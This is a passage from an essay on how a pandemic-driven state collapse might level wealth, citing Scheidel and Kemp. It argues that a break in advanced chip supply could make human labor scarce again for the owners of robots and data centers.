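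The links between modern businesses could also turn one kind of shock into another. Scheidel told Quartz that killing just 10 percent of people at random might destabilize a modern economy, whereas medieval Europe lost about half its people and kept farming. A pandemic too small to make labor scarce might therefore still cause state collapse, which Scheidel considers the most reliable leveler. By Kemp's Somalia-Denmark rule, the people who had relied most on the state would also suffer badly.

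Such a collapse could also bring back the scarcity of labor that AI had removed. Robots and data centers need power, spare parts and new chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. If those factories stopped, existing chips would stay in use until they failed, and nobody could replace them. The owners of the robots and data centers would then need people again to grow their food and guard their property.
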